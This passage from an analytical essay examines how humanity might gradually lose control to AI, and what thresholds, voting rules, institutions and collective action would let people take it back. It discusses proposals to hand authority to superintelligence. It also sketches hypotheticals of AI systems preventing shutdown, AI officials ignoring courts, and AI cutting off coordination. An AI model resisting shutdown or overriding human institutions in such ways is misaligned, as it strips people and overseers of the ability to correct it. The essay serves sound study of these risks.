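Most people might hope that the few would look after them. Duvenaud accepts that the very rich could keep humanity alive with a small part of their fortunes, but he expects, as he did in the 80,000 Hours interview, that they would find more appealing uses for the resources. Davidson thinks Duvenaud overestimates the cost of supporting everyone now alive. Davidson may well be right, but that support would not by itself give people influence, and a small group that needs no workers or soldiers has little reason to share it.

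### If society changes slowly

Both sides of that exchange assume that very capable AI will quickly take over most work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

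If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people have longer to respond than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Governing is mostly open-ended, so humans may still make the harder decisions after AI has taken over the routine work.

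A slow society is also slow to correct its mistakes, though. A legislature that takes ten years to let AI judge benefit claims may take another ten to notice that the judgements are bad and reverse them. The extra time helps only if reform moves faster than adoption. A company can adopt AI without asking its rivals, but taking AI out of an industry usually requires a law that binds them all. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle to progress, so they aren't defending existing arrangements for their own sake. They give a reason to expect time for correction, but people still have to use that time.

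### Giving control away on purpose

Some people may not want to correct the decline. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cites people familiar with discussions inside the company. The argument is that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep those decisions for themselves. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

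Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when speaking of life-critical decisions, though he has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Amodei rejected the report the same day. According to Castro, he called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing.

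Rival executives, including Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had already spoken against a handover, which Altman called a "terrible idea". A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei complains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

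Almost everyone in this dispute says publicly that people should stay in charge, while selling systems that do more of the work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, but gradual disempowerment happens as people hand over tasks. A benefits office might let AI draft its letters, then assess claims, then propose rule changes, without anyone ever voting to let AI govern. Correction depends on whether the office could still take each task back.

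Davidson would welcome many such transfers. He thinks not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because such AI might be less selfish and more competent than human leaders and could increase people's effective control. This fits his other arguments as long as people can still dismiss the AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), goes further. He would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If they were wrong, they would already have given up the means of correcting the mistake.

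Others expect a handover without wanting one. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this view a "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. A shared belief like this can cause a coordination failure.

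It is hard to say how common either attitude is. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the AI companies. Williams also says that the general public strongly opposes it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when the essay appeared, so the percentages are best read as an impression. If they are roughly right, support for a handover is strongest among the people building AI, and most people who would want the decline corrected belong to the larger group that Davidson expects to lose influence first.

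## The view that no single threshold exists

The third position is that there is no point after which people could not regain control, or at least none that holds for everybody and for every way of responding. This differs from expecting people to correct the decline in time, since someone who expects that can still believe such a point exists. A reader argued for the third position in a review of Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written for the forum LessWrong's review of its 2020 posts. The reviewer agreed that people have to prevent an outcome before it happens, but objected that the post seemed to treat the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it is a feature of somebody's plans and the interventions available to them.

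### The falling ball

The reviewer's example is a falling ball with a mass of 1 kg. When does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? That depends on what there is to stop it with. Suppose it is a net that breaks if the ball has too much momentum, which is mass times speed. Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds this one has a momentum of 9.8*t* kg·m/s. A net that can hold a momentum of *X* will catch it until *t* = *X*/9.8 seconds. (The reviewer gives *X* in units of force, but the force of gravity on the ball stays the same as it falls, and the formula works only if *X* is a momentum.)

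Suppose the ball always falls the same way, from 44.1 metres, and lands after three seconds with a momentum of 29.4. A net that can stop a momentum of 9.8 can no longer catch the ball after one second, and a net that can stop 19.6 can no longer catch it after two. A net that can stop 30 can catch the ball at any height, so with that net there is no point of no return before the ground.

On this view, nobody can work out when it will be too late and then use that date to choose measures for controlling AI, because the date depends on the measures. A government told it has until 2032 to act should therefore ask which measures the forecast assumed. If the forecast assumed only voluntary promises by companies, a treaty with inspectors might still work in 2035.

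In the example, the ball's fall does not weaken the net, but losing control to AI can weaken people's ability to regain it. A parliament that has lost its expert staff, for instance, is worse at writing the law that would bring them back. People can also improve their ability to regain control while they are losing it, such as by getting better at auditing AI systems. The last moment to act could therefore be earlier or later than an estimate based on today's tools.

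Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, where *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the consequential capabilities of AI and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. They treat both quantities as changing. Control may still be adequate when the gap grows, if the safeguards had a margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and the gap provides no universal safety threshold.

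### Influence lost in small amounts

The reviewer also doubted that influence disappears at any particular time, arguing that anyone pessimistic about aligning AI should think most of the loss has already happened, spread over countless small events. In the reviewer's examples, humanity lost a little influence when OpenAI launched, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the alignment problem, and when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if nobody can align AI at all, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, but added that looking for a single date is a mistake.

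On this view, the point of no return has no single date, because it depends on what one assumes people might have done instead. A later historian could date the AI takeover itself, which would be a physical event.

These examples mix missed chances with lost abilities. When Wiener carried on with other work, humanity missed a chance, but people in 1961 could still do everything they could have done in 1959. A ministry that dismisses its last auditors, however, loses an ability. Only lost abilities lower *h*, so a long history of missed chances is poor evidence about whether *h* has a critical level.

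A gradual cause can also have a sudden effect. Rust weakens a bridge slowly, but the bridge can still collapse all at once. The reviewer's argument allows for this, since the reviewer claims only that an identifiable point of no return would be surprising and would need an explanation. Strong enough reinforcing feedback loops would explain it. The argument puts the burden of proof on people who believe in a tipping point, which seems fair, but it doesn't refute them.

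### Whose influence, and since when

Kokotajlo, who had defined the point of no return relative to a particular "we", agreed with most of this but rejected the claim that most of the loss must already have happened. He had meant to measure the loss from the group's current influence, so even a group that had much more influence five years ago reaches its point of no return when it loses most of what it has now.

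That is sensible for planning, because nobody can use influence they lost five years ago. Over longer periods, however, it lets the threshold fall along with *h*. Suppose a group passes its point of no return when it loses nine tenths of its present influence. People at *h* = 0.6 would then put the point at 0.06. If *h* fell to 0.2 and a new generation took that as normal, they would put it at 0.02. Each generation could truthfully say that it had not reached its point of no return while *h* kept falling. Anyone asking whether people could win back what they had lost therefore has to specify a starting date as well as a group.

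Another commenter defended the post because planners need some notion of a point of no return. If every conceivable action counts as an intervention, there is basically never such a point, since someone could always type in the code for a safe superintelligence. So planners have to consider only what people might realistically do. They also need markers between the present and the final disaster. The commenter compared this to the film *Armageddon*, where the crew must blow up the asteroid early enough for it to miss the Earth, so their deadline comes before the impact. For AI, one marker might be the year in which a regulator can no longer test a new system without its developer's help. Such a marker is only approximate, but planners can use it to see which kind of influence they are losing and roughly how fast.

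By the end, the reviewer saw no substantive disagreement with this defence, but thought that an author who uses a simplified model should say so. Kokotajlo offered to add such a statement if the post got further in the review.

### How much control people have today

People can only lose control that they have, and it isn't obvious how much they have now. In another online discussion, about gradual disempowerment, a critic gave the example of most citizens in a liberal democracy wanting a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. They can't reliably make this happen even today, because the company has legal protections and the government has to follow procedures. The critic thought that even a much larger majority couldn't count on it, and certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated, so AI may not be changing much.

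Another participant replied that a large majority probably could close the data centre if it cared enough. In the United States, a large majority in Congress with the voters behind it could pass a law to do so, perhaps even against the president's wishes. Majorities that fail tend to leave out the powerful, which shows that power is unevenly spread among humans, but not that humanity has lost it. The critic answered that this unevenness is one reason voters and their representatives often want different things, and that power could shift quickly from the few people who hold it to AI.

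The reply is right that *h* counts the influence of judges and company owners as well as the majority's. But the critic has identified a problem with detecting a loss of control. If a majority tried and failed to close a data centre in 2040, that would not show that AI had reduced people's control, because a majority might have failed in 2026 too. Better evidence would come from comparing similar attempts in both years, including how large the majority had to be, how long the attempt took and whether the company obeyed.

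Political will complicates the comparison because it rises and falls. *AI timelines and points of no return* distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could in theory turn them off but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do so. Its author expects the soft point to come first and thinks it is about as hard to recover from. One reader responded that the soft point had clearly already happened. Another asked how there can be a point of no return for something that fluctuates. For example, voters might elect a government that promised to stop AI after a collapse in employment, although four years between elections is a very long time at the present pace of AI development.

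The author replied that the soft point is a more lasting condition, in which institutions are so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This definition is better, but it describes the lack of any institution through which people who change their minds could put that change into effect, rather than a lack of will.

### Five ways to take control back

Suppose AI systems run a country's banks, deciding who gets a loan and whose account to freeze, and people want those decisions back. They might try any of five methods.

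| Means | What it needs | Why it would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer choice | Banks where people still decide, which customers can recognise and afford | The last such bank closes, or households hold too little of the money for banks to care where they take it |
| Ordinary law | Legislators who understand the problem, and officials and courts able to enforce a ban | Nobody in government can tell whether a bank has complied |
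| Constitutional change | Broad agreement that lasts for years | Banking changes faster than the procedure can follow, or the public becomes too divided |
| General strike | Workers whose absence stops something important, with enough savings to hold out | AI does the essential work |
| Physical shutdown | Access to the machines and their power supply, and some other way to make payments | AI systems or their owners can defend the machines, or people would go hungry without them |

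No one has tested these means against AI on this scale, so the table is based on argument. But the reasons in the last column differ enough that all five means would be unlikely to fail in the same year.

Consumer choice could fail early. A bank with human loan officers costs more to run, so it may lose its customers and close, even though many of them would have liked it to survive. Consumer choice can also keep an AI system in use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers because so many users missed it.

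A constitutional amendment could remain possible but come too late. If it takes six years to pass and banks replace their systems every two, people may win the vote on a text that describes arrangements that no longer exist. The success of a strike depends instead on how much of the essential work AI does, so a strike might fail even while parliament still functions well. Physical shutdown needs the fewest people, perhaps only some engineers and a few soldiers, but it does the most damage.

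Two countries could therefore have the same *h*, say 0.4, but different prospects. In one, AI does nearly all the work, but legislators still understand the laws they pass and companies obey them. In the other, workers are still essential, but parliament approves whatever its AI systems draft. A strike would achieve little in the first country and a lot in the second, and the reverse is true of a new law.

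Most of these means would also weaken gradually before they failed. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a similar action later could bring similar benefits with similarly little harm. A strike that would close every bank today might close only a third of them in ten years. Whether the later strike would work depends on how much control people are trying to recover, so the threshold for even a single means varies with that goal.

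### When the means fail together

People who lose one of these means can use another to restore it. For example, a strike could force a reluctant parliament to pass a law requiring every bank to let customers have a person decide on their loan, which would give customers back a choice. A group therefore can't reach its point of no return until the last means that works by itself has failed. If strikes stopped working in 2035, laws in 2045 and physical shutdown in 2050 (all invented dates), the point would come in 2050 at the earliest. It could come later, because a strike and a law might succeed together when each was too weak alone. Finding another means may make the date later but can't make it earlier.

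But the means may fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one pathway to catastrophe shows little about the overall risk until the alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities have also been examined. Pathways to recovery can share vulnerabilities too. Voters, strikers and customers all need to find out what other people want, and most of them need working phones and bank accounts. If AI systems controlled both and used them to keep people apart, several means could fail within days. That would come close to the single point of no return that the reviewer thought very unlikely.

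The reviewer's objection therefore rules out a universal value of *h* below which nobody can recover anything. Each means of recovery still has its own threshold, which depends on who is using it, when and for what. Some of these thresholds are much easier to find than others. For example, constitutions set the number of votes needed to change the law, but nobody knows how many strikers it would take to win back control of a banking system.

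## What share is needed to block a change and what share to reverse one

Voting rules set exact thresholds for blocking and reversing a change. If a body can change its rules only with at least a share *s* of the votes, a united group needs *s* to make a change or undo an earlier one. To block a change, it needs just over 1 − *s*, because its opponents then hold less than *s*. Under a two-thirds rule, making or undoing a change takes two-thirds of the votes, and blocking one takes just over a third.

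| Group's share of the votes | Can it make or undo a change alone? | Can it block a change? | Part of the other votes it needs to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | Yes | None |
| 60% | No | Yes | A sixth |
| 40% | No | Yes | Four ninths |
| 30% | No | No | Just over half |

At 60% the group can no longer repeal a law that it passed by itself at 70%. At 40% it has the same powers under this rule as at 60%, but it needs far more allies to change a law and can no longer win a simple-majority vote by itself. At 30% it also loses its veto, so the other side can pass anything it wants, perhaps including a new voting rule that makes it harder for the group to regain power.

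If a change needs a share *s* of the votes, a group with between 1 − *s* and *s* can block new changes but cannot reverse old ones by itself. This range is 2*s* − 1 wide, which is zero under a simple majority, 33 percentage points under a two-thirds rule and 50 points under a three-quarters rule. A stricter rule therefore protects a shrinking group for longer but makes it harder for the group to get back what it has already given up. If a country required three quarters of the votes both to hand a decision to AI and to take it back, a group with 30% could block every new handover but would need 75% to cancel an old one. A constitution could instead require three quarters to delegate and only half to revoke.

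These voting rules are a clear example of how a group can lose the power to reverse a change long before it loses the power to block one. The shares of votes they require are not values of *h*, though, because AI systems have no votes in parliaments or shareholders' meetings, and people who hold every seat may still vote as their AI advisers recommend.

### Rules in force

In the Council of the European Union, a minister from each of the 27 member states votes on EU laws. Under the consolidated EU treaty (European Union, 2020), a law needs support from at least 55% of the members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Today 55% means 15 states, so any 13 can block a law, whatever their population. A smaller group can block one if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people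 but cannot block a law without a fourth state.

The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, and an abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. The blocking threshold also depends on who makes the proposal. If it comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, a second treaty raises the requirement to 72% of members, so eight states are enough to block (European Union, 2016). States that fall short of a block may still be able to delay a decision. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* describes a rule that lets opponents ask for a postponement if they have 55% of what a block requires, which in population terms is about 19%.

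Article V of the US Constitution sets a higher bar. Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called by two thirds of the states, can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. With 50 states, ratification takes 38, so 13 can block it. The 13 least populous states have less than 5% of the country's people. Undoing an amendment takes another amendment. When the United States adopted Prohibition in 1919, any 13 of the 48 states could have stopped the ban on alcohol. Its opponents later needed 36 states to repeal it, which they got in 1933.

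Company law has more thresholds. Under Germany's Stock Corporation Act, amending a company's articles normally takes three quarters of the share capital represented at the shareholders' meeting. If every shareholder attends, a founding family that gradually sells its shares loses its powers in stages. With 80% it can rewrite the articles alone. With 60% it still wins ordinary votes but needs other shareholders' support to amend the articles. With 30% it can no longer win ordinary votes alone but can still block amendments. With 10% it cannot block amendments but can still demand a meeting, which takes 5%. If the family keeps 4% and a single owner holds the other 96%, that owner can force it to sell.

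Lawyers call this forced sale a squeeze-out. In Germany the main shareholder normally needs 95% of the capital. The United Kingdom's Companies Act requires three quarters of the votes for a special resolution and allows a squeeze-out by a bidder who acquires 90% of the shares that a takeover offer covers.

Low attendance can greatly reduce the share needed to block or pass a change. If the holders of only 60% of a German company's capital come to the meeting, just over 15% of all shares can block an amendment and 45% can pass one.

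### The closest thing to a final threshold

Of all these rules, the squeeze-out is the closest legal model of a point of no return, because it leaves the shareholder with no vote, while a shareholder who loses an ordinary vote can try again next year. It also takes effect abruptly, since holders of 6% and 4% have almost equally little say in ordinary votes, but a dominant owner can remove only the 4% holder.

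Whether the family can be squeezed out also depends on who owns the other 96%. If it is split among thousands of unconnected investors, none of them can force the family to sell. The same may be true of people and AI. People with 4% of all influence would be in a much worse position facing one AI system, or many that acted together, than facing hundreds of rival systems that each sought human allies. A threshold stated only as a value of *h* would leave out this difference.

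The analogy fails once the minority has been squeezed out. German law requires the main shareholder to pay adequate compensation in cash, and courts can review the price. The family can then buy shares in another company. These protections work because a state has authority over the company and other companies exist. Humanity would have neither a higher court nor another civilisation to invest in. Legislators also choose the percentage, and in Germany a parent company that absorbs its subsidiary can squeeze out the minority at 90%. So company law is no evidence of where a threshold for *h* would lie, or whether there is one.

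### What a veto doesn't stop

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker studies how a policy's effects can drift while its opponents and defenders fight over its formal text. He argues that this usually happens because circumstances change and the policy doesn't. For example, a programme may cover the same risks as before while families face new ones.

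Hacker's clearest case began in 1974, when Congress passed a law on employee benefits known as ERISA. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, insurers ran most plans and spread medical risks across many firms. Companies then rushed to set up exempt plans, and the exemption repeatedly hindered states that tried to extend health coverage. To keep this arrangement, employers and their allies only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

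A veto normally protects people from a change that would harm them, but after drift, when practice has changed and the law has not, it can protect the change instead. Suppose the law gives officials the final decision, but they gradually come to approve whatever an AI system recommends. People who want real human review then need a new law, and under a two-thirds rule the firms that sell the system can block it if their allies hold just over a third of the votes. Defenders of human control with 40% of the votes could block every bill that weakened it and still lose it through drift, because they would have too few votes to pass a law restoring it.

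Making formal change harder may even encourage the other routes. Hacker argues that drift is most likely where new laws are hard to pass and existing policies give officials little discretion. Officials with a lot of discretion can redirect policies to new purposes, which political scientists call conversion. For example, an agency with a duty to assess claims "by suitable means" could switch to AI without seeking approval. If new laws are fairly easy to pass but an old institution has strong defenders, reformers can build a new one beside it, which is called layering. A government might leave its human-run benefits office unchanged and open a faster AI-run one.

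Hacker's evidence comes from American social policy since the 1970s, so it doesn't show how often drift would happen with AI. Some drift is accidental. But Hacker expects drift, conversion and layering to make later formal change easier when they weaken a policy's supporters. A group that can't stop drift may then lose its power to block formal change.

A group with enough votes for a veto also has to vote together. Under a two-thirds rule, a group with 40% loses its veto if a sixth of its members change sides, and a group with 35% loses it if one in twenty does. Where only votes cast count, a group can also lose its veto if some members don't vote. If a quarter of the 40% don't vote, the other side has 60 votes out of 90, which is exactly two thirds. Groups often fail to act together because members doubt each other. Even when they trust each other, an opponent can win over the members who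 are easiest to satisfy. For example, radiologists might accept AI judges in return for a promise to keep AI out of hospitals.

Finally, a minority's veto has to be enforced. If a government goes ahead with a blocked measure, a court must strike it down and officials must obey the court. If those officials were AI systems that followed the government's instructions instead, the minority could keep 40% of the seats in parliament and win every case it brought, yet be unable to stop the measure.

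### When permission expires

The share needed to take a power back also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a parliament with a two-thirds rule lets AI systems decide asylum claims. If the permission is permanent, critics need two thirds of the votes to withdraw it. If it expires after five years unless two thirds vote to renew it, critics need just over a third, because they only have to refuse. The expiry clause thus lowers the share needed to reverse the change to the share needed to block it. It also helps against drift, since parliament has to vote again on the arrangement as it then stands. If a simple majority can renew the permission, however, critics need half the votes to end it.

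The EU recently made it harder to end its freeze on the assets of Russia's central bank. After it froze them in 2022, all 27 member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could end it. On 12 December 2025, the Council froze the assets without a time limit under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a vote by qualified majority, as the Swedish policy institute SIEPS explains. This removed the risk that Hungary or Slovakia, which have better relations with Moscow than other members, would refuse a renewal, Dawn reports. Roughly 210 billion euros will now stay blocked until at least 15 countries vote to release them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* (2025).

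The majority could do this because the unanimity rule covered only one legal route to the freeze. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure mainly served foreign policy and went beyond the powers that Article 122 gives the EU. SIEPS warns that governments strongly opposed to the move may block future decisions that require unanimity, and that Article 122 allows too little democratic control. An expiry clause for AI would have the same weakness as the unanimity rule if a simple majority could replace the clause with a permanent law.

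Even when a law expires, the activity it permitted may continue. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. In June 2026, attempts in Congress to extend it failed, and ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that it was about to lapse. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a federal court authorises the collection each year, and that the law lets it continue until the authorisation runs out. Companies would still have to hand over data after the lapse, although some lawmakers feared that they might refuse and go to court.

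Section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to government figures that McDaniel cites. The more a government depends on something, the harder it is for legislators to let it expire. If the asylum office has dismissed its human staff by the time its permission runs out, refusing to renew would leave nobody to decide the claims, so critics might not dare to refuse even if they had enough votes. An expiry clause therefore works best with a duty to keep enough trained people, which would cost money every year.

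### Voters who choose the next voters

Some decisions change who gets to vote on the next one. For example, a company's 17 department heads might decide by majority which departments to automate, with each head losing their vote when AI takes over their department. Nine heads can outvote the other eight, automate their departments and share the savings. The next year, five of the nine can do the same to the other four. Later, three of those five can outvote two, and then two can outvote one. Only two heads are then left, and seven of the nine who supported the first cut have lost their own departments.

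*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) analyses this kind of slide mathematically. A club's members have a fixed order of seniority, and each period they vote on how large the club should be in the next. Roberts assumes that junior members gain more from a larger club than senior ones do. Under this assumption, the club chooses the size its median member prefers, and it either only grows or only shrinks until its size stops changing.

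In one version of the model, each member wants the club to be as small as possible without being excluded. Suppose the median member gets *a* a year from the present club, would get *b* for one year in a club half the size, and would get *c* a year after being excluded. A weight δ between 0 and 1 measures how much next year counts relative to this one. The member votes for the cut if

(1 − δ)*b* + δ*c* > *a*.

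With *a* = 10, *b* = 14 and *c* = 6, this holds when δ is below 0.5. So members who care mainly about the coming year vote for a cut that leads to their own exclusion later, while more patient members prevent further cuts. A supermajority rule would slow the process. If each cut needed two thirds of the votes, the club could exclude at most a third of its members at a time, since those about to lose their places would vote against it.

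Foresight can also stop a slide when nobody fears exclusion. Suppose the median member of a club of 13 would prefer 12. Cutting the club to 12 would make a more senior member the median, and that member would then cut it to 10 for good. If a member's yearly loss is the square of the distance from the size they prefer, the first median member loses 1 every year by staying at 13. By cutting to 12, that member loses nothing in the first year and 4 every year after that. With a discount factor of δ, the total losses are 1/(1 − δ) and 4δ/(1 − δ), so the member prefers to stay at 13 whenever δ is more than a quarter.

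Such a stopping point is fragile, because the club stays at 13 only because its members fear what would happen at 12. If an unexpected event brings it down to 12, it goes on to 10 and does not return. A government might likewise refuse for years to automate part of its army because it expects the next government to automate the rest. A war could force it to take that first step, and its earlier refusal would then no longer prevent the rest from being automated.

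*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) extends this reasoning to political systems. In one example, the elite in an absolute monarchy would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least, so a far-sighted elite keeps the absolute monarchy. Foresight can therefore prevent recovery as well as decline. Similarly, the owners of an AI company might not object to the public having one seat on the board, but refuse to grant it because they expect it to lead to public control.

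Foresight protects people much less when they can move in very small steps. In the club of 13, even the smallest possible cut gives the decision to someone with clearly different wishes. Gieczewski (2020), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, studies organisations that can adjust their policies by any amount, such as cities that people freely move into and out of. Suppose a city has a tax rate of 20% and its median voter wants 18%. A rate of 18% would attract a population whose median voter wants 16%, a rate of 16% would attract one whose median voter wants 15%, and so on until the rate reached 10%. Gieczewski shows that voters who foresee this still cut the rate, but in smaller steps, and that the city ends up at 10% however patient they are, though greater patience slows the decline.

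Handing work to AI is usually more like the city than the club, because an office can automate one form at a time. In such cases, foresight might delay the outcome without changing it. Foresight is more likely to change the outcome when a decision is hard to divide, such as whether AI may launch weapons without human approval. Both models assume that voters can predict what later voters will want, which is difficult when the technology keeps changing.

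People who can't predict the consequences can still try to learn from experience, but Gieczewski and Kosterina (2024), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, find that this can fail when members are free to leave. Bad results make everyone more pessimistic about an experiment, but they also drive out the organisation's most cautious members. Under some conditions the departures have the larger effect, and the organisation may continue the experiment forever, even as the evidence against it grows. For example, if a hospital's trial of AI diagnosis went badly, the doctors most worried about it might resign and leave the decision to colleagues who still believed in it.

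## When people can still act together

A strike or a refusal to pay taxes, unlike a vote, has no written threshold for success, and each person has to decide whether to join without knowing what the others will do. People can therefore fail to win back influence because they do not coordinate, even when they still have enough influence to succeed. For example, a strike that half of a bank's employees could win may fail because each employee expects few others to join.

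### The regime-change model

Economists analyse this problem with games of regime change. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) applies one to currency crises, bank runs and revolutions. Each member of a large population either acts against the existing order or does nothing. The order falls if the share who act, *A*, is at least θ, which measures the order's strength. If θ = 0.4, the order falls when at least 40% of people act. If θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone acts, and if θ is 0 or less, it falls even if no one does.

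A person who does nothing gets 0. A person who acts pays a cost *c*, between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the order falls, which leaves 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure. If the person thinks success has probability *p*, acting is worth

*p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*.

So people act only if they think the chance of success is at least *c*. At a cost of 0.3, that means a chance of at least 30%.

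If everyone knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, the model would have two stable outcomes, one in which everyone acts because they expect others to and one in which nobody acts because they expect others not to. In reality people have to estimate θ, and their estimates differ a little. If these private estimates are precise and people share no strong prior belief about θ, only one outcome remains. The order falls if θ is below 1 − *c* and survives if θ is above it.

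The result follows from how people decide whether to act. Everyone whose estimate of θ is below some cutoff acts, and everyone whose estimate is above it does not. A person whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether it is among the lowest or the highest in the population. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that such a person should treat every value of *A* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that *A* reaches θ is then 1 − θ. At the cutoff, acting and doing nothing are equally attractive, so this probability must equal *c*, which gives θ = 1 − *c*.

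An attempt fails at θ = 0.9 with *c* = 0.3 because doubt spreads from one person to the next, even though people know quite accurately that 90% would be enough and all of them would gain. Someone who estimates θ at well over 1 stays at home whatever others do. Someone with a slightly lower estimate knows that such people may exist and that success needs almost everybody, so they stay at home too. This gives people with still lower estimates a reason to do the same, and the same reasoning applies to each lower estimate down to 1 − *c*.

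### How much control is enough

Suppose that reversing a handover to AI takes 30% of all control, and that people hold a share *h*, divided equally among them. If a fraction *A* of them act, they bring *A* × *h* to the attempt, so they succeed if *A* is at least 0.3/*h*, which is the model's θ. If *h* is below 0.30, they fail even if everyone acts. When people doubt each other, action also requires θ to be at most 1 − *c*, so it fails if *h* is below 0.3/(1 − *c*). That minimum is about 0.43 for *c* = 0.3 and 0.75 for *c* = 0.6.

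| Human share of control, *h* | Participation needed, 0.3/*h* | Highest cost *c* at which action can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.43 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 86% | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0 |

The cost of taking part therefore matters as much as the amount of control people have left. At *h* = 0.6, an attempt can succeed if *c* is 0.4. If employers start firing protesters and *c* rises to 0.55, the attempt fails even though *h* is unchanged.

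These numbers are invented, and the illustration leaves out a lot. It assumes that people have equal influence, which they do not. If a tenth of them held half of all human control at *h* = 0.6, that tenth could reverse the change alone, and if they refused to help, everyone else would have to act. The illustration also assumes that everybody wants the change reversed, that AI systems and their owners never change sides, and that *c* stays the same as *h* falls.

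Another omission makes the result too optimistic. In the model, people think the order might be so weak that it would fall even if nobody acted, which leads the first of them to act. In the illustration, θ is never less than 0.3, so no one has a reason to act first, and it is always possible that nobody acts. The figures of 0.43 and 0.75 are therefore levels below which action fails and above which it may or may not succeed.

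The gain of 1 also goes only to people who act. Most benefits of winning back control, such as better laws, would go to everyone, including those who didn't act, so a selfish person would let others take the risk. For the model to apply, participants must get something that others don't, such as the respect of their colleagues or the satisfaction of having helped.

### Public news and failed attempts

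The limit of 1 − *c* depends on how much people know in common. In the version Angeletos and colleagues use, the outcome is unique only if β ≥ α²/2π, where β is the precision (one divided by the variance) of private estimates and α is the precision of the belief everyone shares at the start. If the shared belief has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of private estimates must be about 0.1 or less. If the shared belief has a standard deviation of 0.1, that limit falls to about 0.025.

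When shared information is stronger than this, more than one outcome can become possible again. A credible public count of people willing to strike might then let a strike succeed at *h* = 0.35. A widespread belief that resistance is hopeless might stop one at *h* = 0.8. AI developers' belief that a handover is inevitable could have this effect if the public came to share it. Morris and Shin point out that public news has more influence than its content alone would justify, because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too.

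Organisers can also change the choice people face. A union might collect pledges to strike that bind only if 75% of the workforce signs. Workers who sign lose little if too few others do, so they would no longer need to guess what the others will do. This works only if employers can't punish people for signing.

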